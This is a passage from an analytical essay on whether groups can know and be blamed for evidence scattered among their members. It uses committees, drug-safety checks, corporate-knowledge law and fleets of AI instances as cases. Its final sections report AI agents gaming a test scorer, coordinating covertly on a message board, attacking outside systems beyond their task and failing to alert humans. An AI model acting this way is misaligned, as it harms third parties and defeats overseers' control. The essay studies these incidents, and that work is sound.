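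How well that reply works depends on why the members disagreed. Perhaps each voted "no" because of something only she had noticed. One had found an error in the candidate's main paper, another had seen him miss classes, and the third knew that he ignored his advisees. If they had told each other, they would have voted "no" in all three areas. The committee's mistake then comes from its members' failure to share what they knew, which individualists can easily explain.

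The members might instead have had the same evidence and honestly disagreed about it. If the candidate was weak only in teaching, two of them misjudged his teaching. Their mistake may have been reasonable, so the fault may lie in the voting procedure. Suppose each member judges each area correctly 80% of the time, with errors independent across members and areas. The table compares voting on each area with a single vote on tenure.

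| Procedure | Deserving candidates refused | Candidates weak in one area given tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each area | 28% | 8.3% |
| Vote on tenure itself | 48% | 4.5% |

Voting on each area lets through nearly twice as many candidates with one weakness but turns away far fewer who deserve tenure, so a university could reasonably prefer it. When it leads to an undeserved promotion, the members and whoever chose the procedure have an excuse. The committee seems to have one too, since it used a sensible method that is sometimes wrong.

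The members could still do better by comparing their overall opinions before they announce the result. If they found that all three opposed tenure, they would have good reason to discuss the case again, and a member who noticed this and said nothing would be at fault.

### Whoever designed or kept the checks

Individualists can also ask who designed ScienceLab's flawed safety checks and who kept using them. If the designer was careless, she is to blame even if she has since left. Individualists can therefore accept that no present member is at fault, as long as they count former members as well.

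The case is harder if everyone who shaped the checks acted reasonably. A laboratory might screen medicines in three independent stages, each of which misses 10% of harmful ones. Only 0.1% of harmful medicines get through all three, and the laboratory accepts up to 1%. The manager of one stage switches to a cheaper test that misses 50%, because she calculates that the overall rate will still be only 0.5%. The other two managers do the same calculation and make the same change. Each manager calculated correctly from what she knew, but 12.5% of harmful medicines now get through.

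But each manager also had a clear reason to tell the others about her change, because it used up a margin of safety that they all relied on. The first to switch could have prevented the failure with a single message, since a manager who knew that one other stage had switched would have calculated a rate of 2.5% and kept the better test. In the case of the three alarms, by contrast, a report from one officer still left her colleagues below the threshold for withdrawal. If the three managers switched at the same time, each should have checked with the others first.

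A similar answer works when passing on information is nobody's job. In another example used to support the Group Justification Thesis, Yuri, a safety inspector, finds that a company's new brake pads crack in cold weather. The messaging system crashes several times before it sends his warning. The managers know that the system barely works. It sends them so many meaningless error alerts that they habitually ignore the alerts, and they ignore Yuri's warning too. Yuri has shared what he should, but the managers are at fault because they knew about the problem with the messaging system and assigned nobody to fix it.

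Evidence may also be spread over people who never worked together. Suppose ScienceLab's check should miss 1% of harmful medicines but misses 5%. Ten managers run it one after another, each handling 20 harmful medicines, and each later learns of one that got through. Even a working check would give each manager an 18% chance of at least one miss, so none of them has much reason for concern. Together, however, they have ten misses in 200 medicines. A working check would miss about two, and the chance of it missing ten or more is less than one in ten thousand.

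The last manager could have discovered this by reading her predecessors' files. An individualist can say that she should have done so, or that somebody should have made such reviews part of her job. But nothing in her experience indicated that the check was faulty. For her to be at fault, she must have had a duty to look for problems even without any sign of one, and Collins would say that this duty makes sense only because the laboratory ought to have reliable checks. So the individualist may find a member at fault here but still has to explain why she had a duty to look.

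To clear every member, we would have to add that the managers did review the old files, that the records were wrong, that the clerk who kept them was careful, and so on. Each addition makes the laboratory look less like a wrongdoer and more like the victim of an accident. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to blame ScienceLab, because the facts that excuse its members also tend to excuse the group.

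The households that share a well and can't ask each other anything are a better example for opponents of individualism. None was at fault for keeping its result to itself, but the failure was no accident either, since the households could have prevented it without learning anything new. It is therefore easier to say that the households failed together than that ScienceLab did. An individualist has to reply that they were unlucky in what they expected of each other, or that one of them should have found some way to communicate. However, few organisations restrict communication between their members this much.

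### Blame and repair

People who judge that ScienceLab is "accountable" may mean that it has a duty to put things right, rather than that it is to blame. De Haan takes blame to involve attitudes such as resentment and indignation, to which guilt would be a fitting response. A duty to put things right doesn't depend on any of these. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to put out a fire should normally offer to pay for the glass, although she did the right thing and has nothing to feel guilty about.

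ScienceLab could owe its patients treatment and compensation in the same way. It made the medicine, presumably stood to gain from selling it, and could have insured itself more easily than a patient could. These are reasons for it to bear the cost even if its checks could not have been better. Individualists can accept these reasons too, since they imply nothing about whether ScienceLab did wrong or ought to have known.

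Simion and colleagues argue in a note that ScienceLab's responsibility is moral and not just legal. If the law holds ScienceLab accountable, they say, we can always ask whether it should, and if it should, there is a moral responsibility behind the legal one. But the moral reason might be only that it is fairer for ScienceLab to pay than for its patients to. That would justify making ScienceLab pay but not blaming it, so their argument doesn't establish that the group is blameworthy while its members aren't.

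We can test which judgement we are making by supposing that ScienceLab has fully compensated its patients, told them everything and replaced the checks. If the scientists had known about the flaw all along, the patients would still have reason to resent what ScienceLab did to them. If nobody knew or could have been expected to find out, it is much less clear that the patients would have anything left to resent. If ScienceLab kept the old checks after learning of the flaw, the patients would have good reason to resent this, but by then its members would also know about the flaw.

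## How courts treat knowledge split among employees

Many white-collar crimes, including fraud and money laundering, require that the defendant acted knowingly. When the defendant is a company and each employee knew only some of the relevant facts, the court has to decide whether the company knew all of them. The best-known ruling on this question is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), from the First Circuit, a federal appeals court.

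### Thirty-one withdrawals

US banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government within 15 days. Wilfully failing to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough went to one branch of the bank 31 times with two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Each time, he handed the cheques to a teller together and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of this until May 1985, shortly after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

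McDonough and two former head tellers stood trial with the bank, and all three were acquitted. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the First Circuit upheld the verdict.

The trial judge had told the jury it could find that the bank knew of its duty to report if one employee knew of it through her work, or if several employees each knew part of the rule. If A knew one facet, B another and C a third, the judge said, "the bank knows them all." The bank objected that this let the jury convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. The First Circuit answered that companies divide knowledge into compartments, and that what a company knows about an operation is the sum of those compartments. A company therefore can't plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had all the information. Lawyers call this the *collective knowledge doctrine*.

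A conviction required a wilful failure to report as well as knowledge. The jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge told the jurors to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff of the law, check that they obeyed it, respond to warnings and carry out its own policies. The jury could therefore combine what different employees knew, but it couldn't treat several innocent failures as a wilful one.

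### How scattered the knowledge was

The judge let the jury combine the employees' knowledge of the reporting rule. According to the First Circuit, McDonough always gave all his cheques to one teller, who handed him the whole sum at once, so that teller had all the facts about the withdrawal. Yet the case is often taken to be about information that no employee had in full. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, describes McDonough using a different teller for each transaction, so that no teller knew the total.

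Even that knowledge may not have been split among employees. All branch managers and head tellers had received a May 1983 memo with instructions to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. The branch manual and the back of the reporting form had similar instructions, and an auditor had discussed the rule with both head tellers. A former teller testified that one of them, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker and was splitting his withdrawals to avoid a report.

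The bank later learned, on 7 August 1984, that law-enforcement agencies were investigating McDonough, and its branch manager and head teller heard specifically that his transactions were reportable. The bank still had time to report his withdrawal of 31 July but didn't do so.

The jury could therefore have convicted the bank without adding anyone's knowledge together, and we can't tell whether it did. The drug maker with three alarms avoids this ambiguity because it had no employee like Murphy. Under the First Circuit's rule, the company knew of all three alarms because each officer learned of hers at work. But the alarms didn't settle whether the medicine was harmful, so a prosecutor would more plausibly accuse the company of recklessness, which Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, defines as unjustifiably disregarding a known substantial risk. No officer was reckless,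 since each was right to keep selling at a 17% risk. The company would be reckless only if the court treated the company as knowing about the 77% risk.

### Adding up innocent parts

The main criticism of the doctrine, which the bank made, is that it punishes negligence as if it were knowledge. Elliott gives the example of a tax preparer whose employee unknowingly submits a return containing false information. A colleague knew it was false but was out sick that day. On a broad reading of the doctrine, the firm knowingly submitted a false return, even though the only thing that went wrong was the colleague's absence.

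Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein criticized this broad reading in a 1997 article. According to Elliott, they argued that Bank of New England and the cases before it had depended on wilful blindness, meaning the company had deliberately avoided finding out. The evidence about Murphy and the memo supports their argument. On their view, the tax preparer is innocent, and so is a drug maker that never considered whether its offices needed to compare results.

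Elliott objects that wilful blindness makes no sense here, because if the employees' knowledge is the company's, the company already knows what it is supposedly avoiding. But a company that has the facts can still avoid the conclusion by keeping the facts apart. If an executive tells three safety officers never to discuss their results because he is afraid of what the results might show together, he is avoiding something nobody in the company yet knows.

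Some later American courts have also limited the doctrine. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in the government's racketeering case against Philip Morris and other cigarette makers, doubted that a court could combine several employees' states of mind to find that a company had fraudulent intent. In 2010 the same court set aside a verdict against Science Applications International Corporation under the False Claims Act because the trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew. The Act already covers reckless disregard of the truth, and the court thought that combining innocent employees' knowledge would extend it further than Congress intended.

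Writers disagree about how widely American courts accept the doctrine. Diamantis wrote in 2019 that most federal circuits require prosecutors to find a single employee with all the knowledge needed for a conviction. Elliott, writing more recently, says that most circuits have adopted the doctrine, but that its soundness and scope remain controversial and courts rarely apply it. A company in the drug maker's position in 2026 therefore couldn't be sure which rule a court would apply, and the rule might depend on where prosecutors brought the case and which statute they used.

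### Judging how a company handles information

Diamantis thinks both rules fail to distinguish information from knowledge. Someone holding $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether she has five dollars, but she doesn't know that she has only $4.94 until she adds the amounts up. Under the single-employee rule, information scattered among employees can never count as knowledge, while under the collective rule all of it may count.

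He proposes a sliding test with two factors. *Effort* is the burden of managing the information, and *obviousness* is how well similar companies would have handled the same information. A court can therefore expect more of a large drug maker than of a small one, and more of a drug maker than of a furniture shop.

Connecting the three alarms would have taken two phone calls, and a competitor with the same reports would probably have noticed that every region had raised an alarm, so there is a strong case that the company knew of the pattern. The contaminated batch is a harder case because, although anyone with both facts would see the conclusion at once, one of the officers had no sign that her fact mattered. The effort of managing the information then includes setting up a system that automatically matches batches to factories.

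Diamantis's test resembles Brown's view that ignorance excuses a group if we could not reasonably have expected it to know. Like other standards that compare a group with its peers, it can excuse a bad practice that the peers share. If every drug maker kept its regional reports apart, a court that went by their actual performance would find the pattern less obvious. The court could avoid this by asking how a *well-run* competitor would have performed, but it would then need an independent standard of good management.

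Elliott suggests a similar approach, drawn from *management cybernetics*, the study of how large organisations regulate themselves. Courts would ask whether a company's internal controls could take in the kinds of information the law required it to act on, without referring to the company's mind. The tax preparer could defend itself by showing that its employee's silence went against both its policies and its usual way of carrying them out. A company whose controls could never have caught the problem would not have this defence.

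This seems a fairer question than whether the employees' knowledge adds up, although Elliott's main example doesn't quite fit it. He says the Bank of New England's controls recognised only single transactions above $10,000. But the bank's memo and manual told staff to combine transactions, and the staff failed to do it. So a court has to look at how a company applies its rules as well as what the rules are.

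### Duties to record, pass on and look up

German courts have reached a comparable position in private law through a duty to organise information. In decisions about sales of defective and contaminated land, the Federal Court of Justice has held that an organisation counts as knowing what a properly organised one would have had on file. Employees must record information that is likely to matter later, pass it on to colleagues who need it, and look it up when there is reason to. The court reasons that people who deal with an organisation should be no worse off than if they had dealt with one person. A single seller who had learned of the contamination would remember it or have a note of it, so an organisation should still count as knowing after the employee who knew has retired.

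By this standard the drug maker knew of all three alarms, because a drug maker should record and circulate safety results. The tax preparer's case would depend on whether a properly run firm would have put the colleague's discovery in the client's file before he fell ill.

The German court has not extended this approach to every kind of wrong. In 2016 it held that what several employees knew could not be combined to establish the intent required for a claim that a company had deliberately and immorally harmed someone. So when deciding who bears the cost of a bad sale, it treats a company as knowing what it should have had on file, but it requires more to find that a company acted immorally.

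In the Australian case *Krakowski v Eurolynx Properties* (1995), a company sold a shop without telling the buyers about a side agreement that had given the tenant a financial incentive to take the lease. The High Court, the country's highest court, held that a company that divides a transaction among several officers is still responsible for what each of them knows. Later judges have had to decide how far this rule extends, and one common test is whether the employee with the information had a duty and an opportunity to pass it on.

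That duty was missing in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016). Marija and Dragutin Kojic, who had experience as property developers, put about A$436,000 into a friend's housing project in 2009, in return for half the land. Their manager at the bank, Mr Coombe, knew that they were paying half the price. Mr Barnden, who managed the friend's company's account, learned that the Kojics couldn't become registered owners in time for the sale. He knew that Coombe was their manager, but the two men didn't discuss it. The bank's mortgage over the whole property secured all the company's debts, and in 2011 the bank took the land and sold it.

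The trial judge combined what the two managers knew, found that the bank had acted unconscionably, and awarded the Kojics A$636,796. Three appeal judges reversed the decision because, according to Banking Day's *Conflicting bankers' obligations does not equal unconscionable conduct*, neither manager had acted unconscionably and neither had a duty to inform the other.

Chief Justice Allsop added that the bank would have done nothing unconscionable even if a court did combine the managers' knowledge. The Kojics had not asked Coombe for advice, and the bank could reasonably assume that people with their experience would find out about the mortgage themselves. So the pooled evidence didn't clearly show that the bank should have acted differently, whereas the drug maker's pooled evidence showed that it should have withdrawn the medicine. A bank also has reason to keep one customer's affairs from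 another, while safety officers working on the same medicine have good reason to share their results. Under the Australian test, the drug maker would probably count as knowing of the three alarms if sharing results was part of the officers' job. If nobody had given them that job, the Australian test, unlike the German rule, would seem to excuse the company because of its own poor organisation.

### Knowledge built into a system

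The High Court of Australia returned to corporate states of mind in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered vocational courses funded through government loans. It removed safeguards from its enrolment process against a known risk that unsuitable people, or people who didn't realise they had enrolled, would still be enrolled on the date when it could claim their fees. The law firm JWS reports that the court unanimously found the college had acted unconscionably.

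Two of the judges, Gordon and Edelman, reasoned that a company can have knowledge and intentions through its systems, so a court needn't find a responsible individual whose state of mind it can attribute to the company. Both cited work by the legal scholar Elise Bant. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) explains her model with a cook who follows a recipe. The cook's actions show that they mean to bake a cake and know the recipe's main steps, even if a machine beats the eggs and a helper folds in the flour without caring how the cake turns out. If the cook keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, we should conclude that they want pancakes. On this model, a company likewise intends what its system is for and knows the system's critical features. If the company says the result was a mistake, it has to prove that.

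Bant acknowledges that the High Court endorsed her model only in part. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people. She thinks this is too narrow, because harmful practices can develop informally and senior officers may not know about them. Australian statutes that attribute a state of mind to a company still generally require a single officer, employee or agent to have had that state of mind.

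The model would not show that the drug maker knew its medicine was probably harmful. The company presumably knows that its three offices each act on their own results, but knowing that nobody combines the reports is different from knowing what they contain. The model would apply more directly if the company had once collected all alarms centrally and then stopped to save money, knowing that it might miss dangerous medicines. That would resemble the college's decision to remove its safeguards. In the college's case, however, an individual also had the relevant knowledge. Mr Wills, its acting chief executive for part of the period, was also liable because he knew the essential facts and took part in what the college did.

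### When the fault has to belong to one senior person

English courts took the opposite approach after the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer responsible for checking didn't make sure they were shut, and the captain, who couldn't see them from the bridge, assumed they were. Managers ashore had turned down requests for warning lights on the bridge.

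Under the common law of the time, a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its controlling mind was also guilty. In a case arising from the inquest, the judges refused to add together the faults of several people to make a case against the company. The later prosecution of the ferry operator collapsed in 1990 because no one that senior was personally guilty.

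This rule favoured large companies, where senior people are furthest from the work. A captain who owned his ferry would have been much easier to convict than a company with many ships. Parliament changed the law with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. It makes an organisation guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors no longer need to show that any one manager committed manslaughter.

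### Which rules fit the reduction

The table applies these rules to the three alarms. For each rule, it shows whether the company would count as knowing what the three reports showed together, and how well the rule fits the view that a group's obligation is nothing more than its members' duties.

| Rule | Did the drug maker know? | Fit with the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One employee must have all the knowledge | No | Good |
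| Add up what all employees learned at work (First Circuit) | Yes | Poor, since the company knows something that nobody in it knows |
| Add it up if employees had a duty and an opportunity to share (Australia) | Yes, if sharing was part of their job | Good, since the result depends on members' duties |
| Ask what a properly organised company would have had on file (Germany) | Yes | Uncertain |
| Ask about effort and obviousness (Diamantis) | Probably | Poor, since the test looks at the company's performance |
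| Ask what the company's system shows (Bant) | It knew that nobody combined reports, not what they contained | Poor |

The German rule could fit either view. An individualist can treat the duty to organise as a duty of the managers, who should have set up the files. But the court places the duty on the organisation and doesn't need to decide which manager broke it. An individualist might accept this as a practical shortcut, because a land buyer can't be expected to find out who failed to set up the files twenty years ago.

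Under all these rules, courts seem more willing to combine employees' knowledge when they are allocating a loss than when they are condemning someone. The German court combines knowledge in sales cases but not in cases of deliberate immoral harm. The judges in Kojic refused to find unconscionable conduct by combining what two blameless managers knew, and even the First Circuit, in a criminal case, required flagrant indifference if no employee had acted wilfully. This pattern matches the difference between having a duty to put things right and being to blame. It gives little support to the claim that a group can deserve blame for failing to combine evidence when its members were all careful.

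### Rules that aim at deterrence

A court may also say that a company "knew" something for reasons that have little to do with what the company was like. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council considered a New Zealand statute that required investors to disclose large shareholdings once they knew they had them. An employee had bought such a holding with his company's authority but without its board's knowledge. The judges held that the company knew, because the statute's purpose required counting the knowledge of whoever bought the shares. If only the board's knowledge had counted, boards would have had an incentive to pay as little attention as possible. The case concerned one person's knowledge, but the same reasoning could justify adding up what several people know.

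Diamantis also worries about incentives. Audits help companies prevent crime, but a company may avoid them because what they reveal can turn innocent conduct into a knowing offence. A rule that is too broad may also lead companies that fear prosecution to spend too much on compliance.

The liability rule can determine whether central filing is the cheaper choice for the drug maker. Suppose that filing all alarms centrally costs $10,000 per medicine and withdrawing a medicine costs the company $1 million in profit. Three alarms occur for 3.32% of medicines, so filing centrally and withdrawing after three alarms costs about $43,200 per medicine on average ($10,000 plus 3.32% of $1 million). If the company is liable only when one employee had all three reports, it can avoid both this cost and any fine by keeping its offices apart. If it is liable whenever its employees had all three reports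 between them, and offenders are always caught, central filing is cheaper when the fine for selling after three alarms is more than about $1.3 million.

But legislators could get the same result without claiming that the company knew anything. They could require central filing and fine companies more than $43,200 per medicine for failing to do it. Once someone at head office had all three reports, the single-employee rule would cover what the company did next. Since both laws would lead the company to combine its reports, the collective knowledge doctrine's deterrent effect is no evidence that companies know what it treats them as knowing. An individualist can support the doctrine as a useful fiction, and someone who thinks companies have knowledge of their own can oppose it as too expensive.

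The doctrine can discourage companies from gathering evidence. A drug maker that faces a heavy fine whenever three offices report safety concerns could avoid it by closing the offices' safety programmes, since there would then be no reports to combine. So a law that counts scattered reports as knowledge also has to require companies to run the checks that produce them.

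## Fleets of AI instances and the companies that run them

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model. Each instance has its own conversation or task and its own context, which is the text it can draw on while it works. A *fleet* is many instances of one model, or of a few models, that one organisation runs at the same time. Instances of a model share its weights, the numbers set by training, but usually not their contexts, so evidence that one instance has read is unavailable to the others unless somebody arranges to share it.

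Suppose the drug maker replaces its three safety officers with three instances of one model. Each sees an alarm in its region, estimates a 17% probability of harm and recommends keeping the medicine on sale. The instances can't communicate with each other, but the company logs everything they read and write, so someone at head office could find all three alarms with a single search. Who, if anyone, had a duty to combine the alarms depends on what a fleet is, whether an instance can have duties, and what the company should do with its logs.

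### One agent, many agents or a tool

In 2025, David Chalmers wrote the most detailed account of what the individual behind a chatbot might be, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026). One candidate is the model, the abstract function that an architecture and a set of weights define. Chalmers rejects it, partly because a model doesn't change during a conversation and partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. Another candidate is the copy of the model on a particular machine, but computers in different states may handle successive turns of one conversation. Chalmers prefers *threads*, which are sequences of instances in which each takes over the conversation's context from the one before.

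On his view, the three instances at the drug maker are three individuals. If the model were the individual, all three alarms would belong to a single agent, and we wouldn't need a theory of groups to conclude that its evidence supported withdrawal. But what an instance reads enters its context and doesn't change the weights, so the alarms aren't combined anywhere in the model. An obligation to act on them could guide the model only after somebody had copied all three into one context or used them in training.

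How chatbots present themselves is a poor guide here. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that a user sees one name and one history, even though several model calls, databases and safety filters may be involved. Asking the model doesn't help either. In a conversation that *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) reproduces, Anthropic's model Claude described two instances as "equally valid expressions of Claudeness", but the paper doesn't assume that such sentences express an inner life.

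A fleet might also be a group agent if its instances have procedures for forming views and making decisions together. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List compared AI systems with organised groups and tentatively argued that AI systems, like companies, might be morally responsible under certain conditions. He also suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody else has accepted liability.

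Finally, a fleet may be only a tool. The three alarms would then be like printouts from three laboratory instruments, and only the company and its staff could have duties regarding them.

| What the fleet is | Whose evidence the three alarms are | Who could have a duty to combine them, besides the company and its staff |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The model's | The model, if it can bring them together |
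| A group agent | The fleet's, if its procedures can retrieve them | The fleet and its instances |
| An unorganised group | Each instance has one | The instances, separately or jointly |
| A tool | The company's, if unread logs count | Nobody |

Blame follows the same pattern, except that the model or its instances would also have to be capable of deserving blame. Whichever description is right, the company built the fleet and holds the logs, so treating instances as agents doesn't relieve the company of any duty.

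### Copies that make the same mistakes

Three alarms from copies of one model are weaker evidence than three alarms from three officers, because the copies may share a blind spot. The figure of 77% assumed independent results. Suppose instead that the three instances judge independently half the time and all give the same result the other half, with each result as reliable as before. The probability of three alarms is then 0.656 if the medicine is harmful and 0.104 if it is safe. Together, the alarms multiply the odds of harm by 6.3 instead of 64, and the probability of harm is only 25%. A company that treated its instances as independent would withdraw the medicine when it should keep selling it.

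Similarity also makes it easier to explain why each instance should share its result without appealing to a shared obligation. Each of the households sharing a well had reason to pin up its test result only if it expected another household to do the same. An instance that knows the others have the same weights, instructions and kind of result has good reason to expect them to do whatever it does, so it can expect its own note to be useful. This explanation weakens as the instances' contexts diverge.

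### What an instance would need in order to report

An instance can have a duty to share or ask only if it is a moral agent, has a channel for doing so, and has a recipient. Whether any current model is a moral agent is an open question, but developers can supply the channel and the recipient. A chatbot can at least tell its user, but an agent in an automated test may have no user, and everything it writes goes into a log.

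Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. The company's remedies include monitoring transcripts continuously, improving its tools for investigating them and checking its contractors more rigorously. These would help staff find out what instances are doing, but none gives an instance a way to raise a problem itself.

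Sharing information requires a recipient whom the sender can expect to read it, or at least a system that brings it to someone's attention. An instance's reasoning is usually in the transcript, but that alone does not mean the instance has reported what it noticed. Similarly, an officer who wrote her alarm in a notebook that went straight into the archive would not have told anyone.

A reporting channel would also need people to sort the reports. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems. If a channel had caught all six but also produced a false report in 1% of the other runs, staff would have received about 1,416 reports. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about six weeks. Reading every run at that speed would take nearly twelve working years, so a channel with many false reports could still be worth having.

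If a developer gives the instances no channel for passing on evidence, individualists can excuse the instances and consider whether the people who designed the system are responsible. Miller's idea of caretaker responsibility fits developers at least as well as managers, because developers decide what each instance can see, whom it can contact and how it is trained to respond.

### What about 1,200 agents told one another

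In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Many of the tasks could not be completed by the permitted method. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Working on OpenAI's premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

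About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were looking for information that would help them trick the test's scorer. (Words such as "told" and "asked" here describe the messages, and leave open whether an agent meant anything by them.)

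Wijk and colleagues sorted about 63,000 of the messages by content.

| Content of the message | Number, 7–13 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | 59% |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 | 30% |
| Results | 6,716 | 11% |

These agents shared information much more readily than the language models that failed hidden-profile tests. They had reason to, because each was stuck and could see from the board that others had similar tasks and might know something useful. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain part of their behaviour.

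The agents sometimes pooled evidence well. Some agents' working environments crashed and restarted without explanation, and one agent asked whether others had seen this too. A few blamed a shortage of memory until more agents reported restarts without one. No agent could have tested such explanations on the one or two restarts it had seen. Eventually an agent built an automatic log of restart times. When one agent tried to force a restart and stopped replying, others warned everyone within about ten minutes not to repeat the experiment.

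The agents also shared a false belief, drawn from a paper about the test, that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but hundreds of agents put great effort into getting past one. Their agreement added little support to the belief because they had drawn it from the same paper.

Whether the board turned these agents into a group agent is debatable. One agent, which had a large budget, assigned work to many others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received tasks from this agent, directly or through others. The agents had conventions for claiming ownership of a job, putting it on hold and vetoing a plan. When one asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But another gave the rest only about 40 seconds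 to object to a risky step, and agents sometimes ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. The agents could make some decisions as a group, but they had no settled procedure for making them.

The board also makes it harder to say where one individual ends. The agent that started it was running low on budget when a new agent arrived with the same task. The older agent sent the new agent its notes, and the new agent called the older one a predecessor in its reasoning. On Chalmers's view, an individual continues when a later instance takes over the conversation's context. Notes are only part of a context, so the new agent was probably a second individual that had learned from the first. If the older agent had handed over its whole context, the evidence would arguably have belonged to one individual throughout.

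### Whether any agent alerted a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that tried to alert people to hacking or cheating by other agents, or considered it. They found none that alerted anyone and between three and six that considered it. According to the AI agent that analysed these cases, some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for another route. "We can notify? No user," one wrote. Some treated the message board as the proper authority, and one asked the board for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs.

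Individual agents held the evidence that the attack was wrong. Many wrote that it was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, but of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined it. Another agent, which knew the attack was out of bounds, gave two reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it." It had noticed the wrong and treated the others' participation as a reason to join in, so this wasn't pluralistic ignorance.

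So if these agents were moral agents, an individualist can fault them without appealing to a group obligation. Each should have refused, as one of them did. It is less clear that each should have told a human, because that depends on whether they could have found a way to do so. If the agents weren't moral agents, the individualist will ask whether the people who ran the test were at fault.

Before the main message board existed, OpenAI was already in roughly the position of a drug officer with one alarm. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused a number of evaluations. Agents had already been leaving messages for each other in that system, and OpenAI erased the messages when it replaced the system with a fresh copy on 6 July. It let the evaluations restart on 7 July, and the main message board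 appeared the following day. OpenAI's own investigation was outside Wijk and colleagues' remit, so their report doesn't establish whether staff had seen the earlier messages. But the outage gave staff a reason to look at what the agents were doing. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only well after others had contained it.

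During the attack, OpenAI's evidence was unread, but it was not scattered in the way the three alarms were. Reading a single transcript from an agent that had joined the attack would have been enough to see that something was badly wrong. Combining all 700 was necessary only to see how large the attack was and how the agents had organised it.

Even after people started looking, AI systems did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues gave the transcripts to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, found a number of errors, and had to rely heavily on the rest. Instances of Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. They suspected that its summaries were too charitable to the agents. If a company's staff learn what one instance did from another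 instance's summary, they may miss whatever both instances would overlook. If nobody reads the summary, the fact is still recorded only in files that no one has read.

### When the records existed and when the company looked

Two other incidents have dates clear enough to compare. For one, Anthropic published the dates of its own review. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the other from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

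| Event in 2026 | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| The records came into existence | From April | 19 June |
| The company found the incident in its records | 24 July, after starting a review on 23 July | By 12 August |
| The company contacted those affected | 27 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of it | 30 July | Late September |

Both discoveries followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. By the time of its discovery, Anthropic had held its earliest record for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April the run happened, and OpenAI had held the Medicare record for up to 54 days. Anthropic then took three days to start notifying the organisations, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify the Australian agency.

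The table shows when the companies found the incidents because it is hard to say when a person first read the records. Anthropic went through 141,006 runs in about two days, and OpenAI's review covered billions. At that scale, software must have done nearly all the searching, though people may have read the transcripts it selected.

Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents by the next day, so by July the obstacle to acting was that nobody had started a search. An individualist will ask who should have started one, and when. Like the last manager at ScienceLab, who would have had to read her predecessors' files, staff may have had no particular sign of trouble before the disclosure about Hugging Face. But the tests gave a powerful model the job of breaking into computers, and the danger to outsiders if the isolation failed was easy to foresee. Anthropic accepts that it and its contractor,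 Irregular, could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the logs in real time and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

Part of the evidence in Anthropic's case had to come from two places. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines Irregular provided did have access. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the mistake. Claude had both pieces of evidence, because it had read the instructions and found itself connected to the internet. In each of the four runs that affected one company, an instance of Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The third model, an internal research model,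 stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

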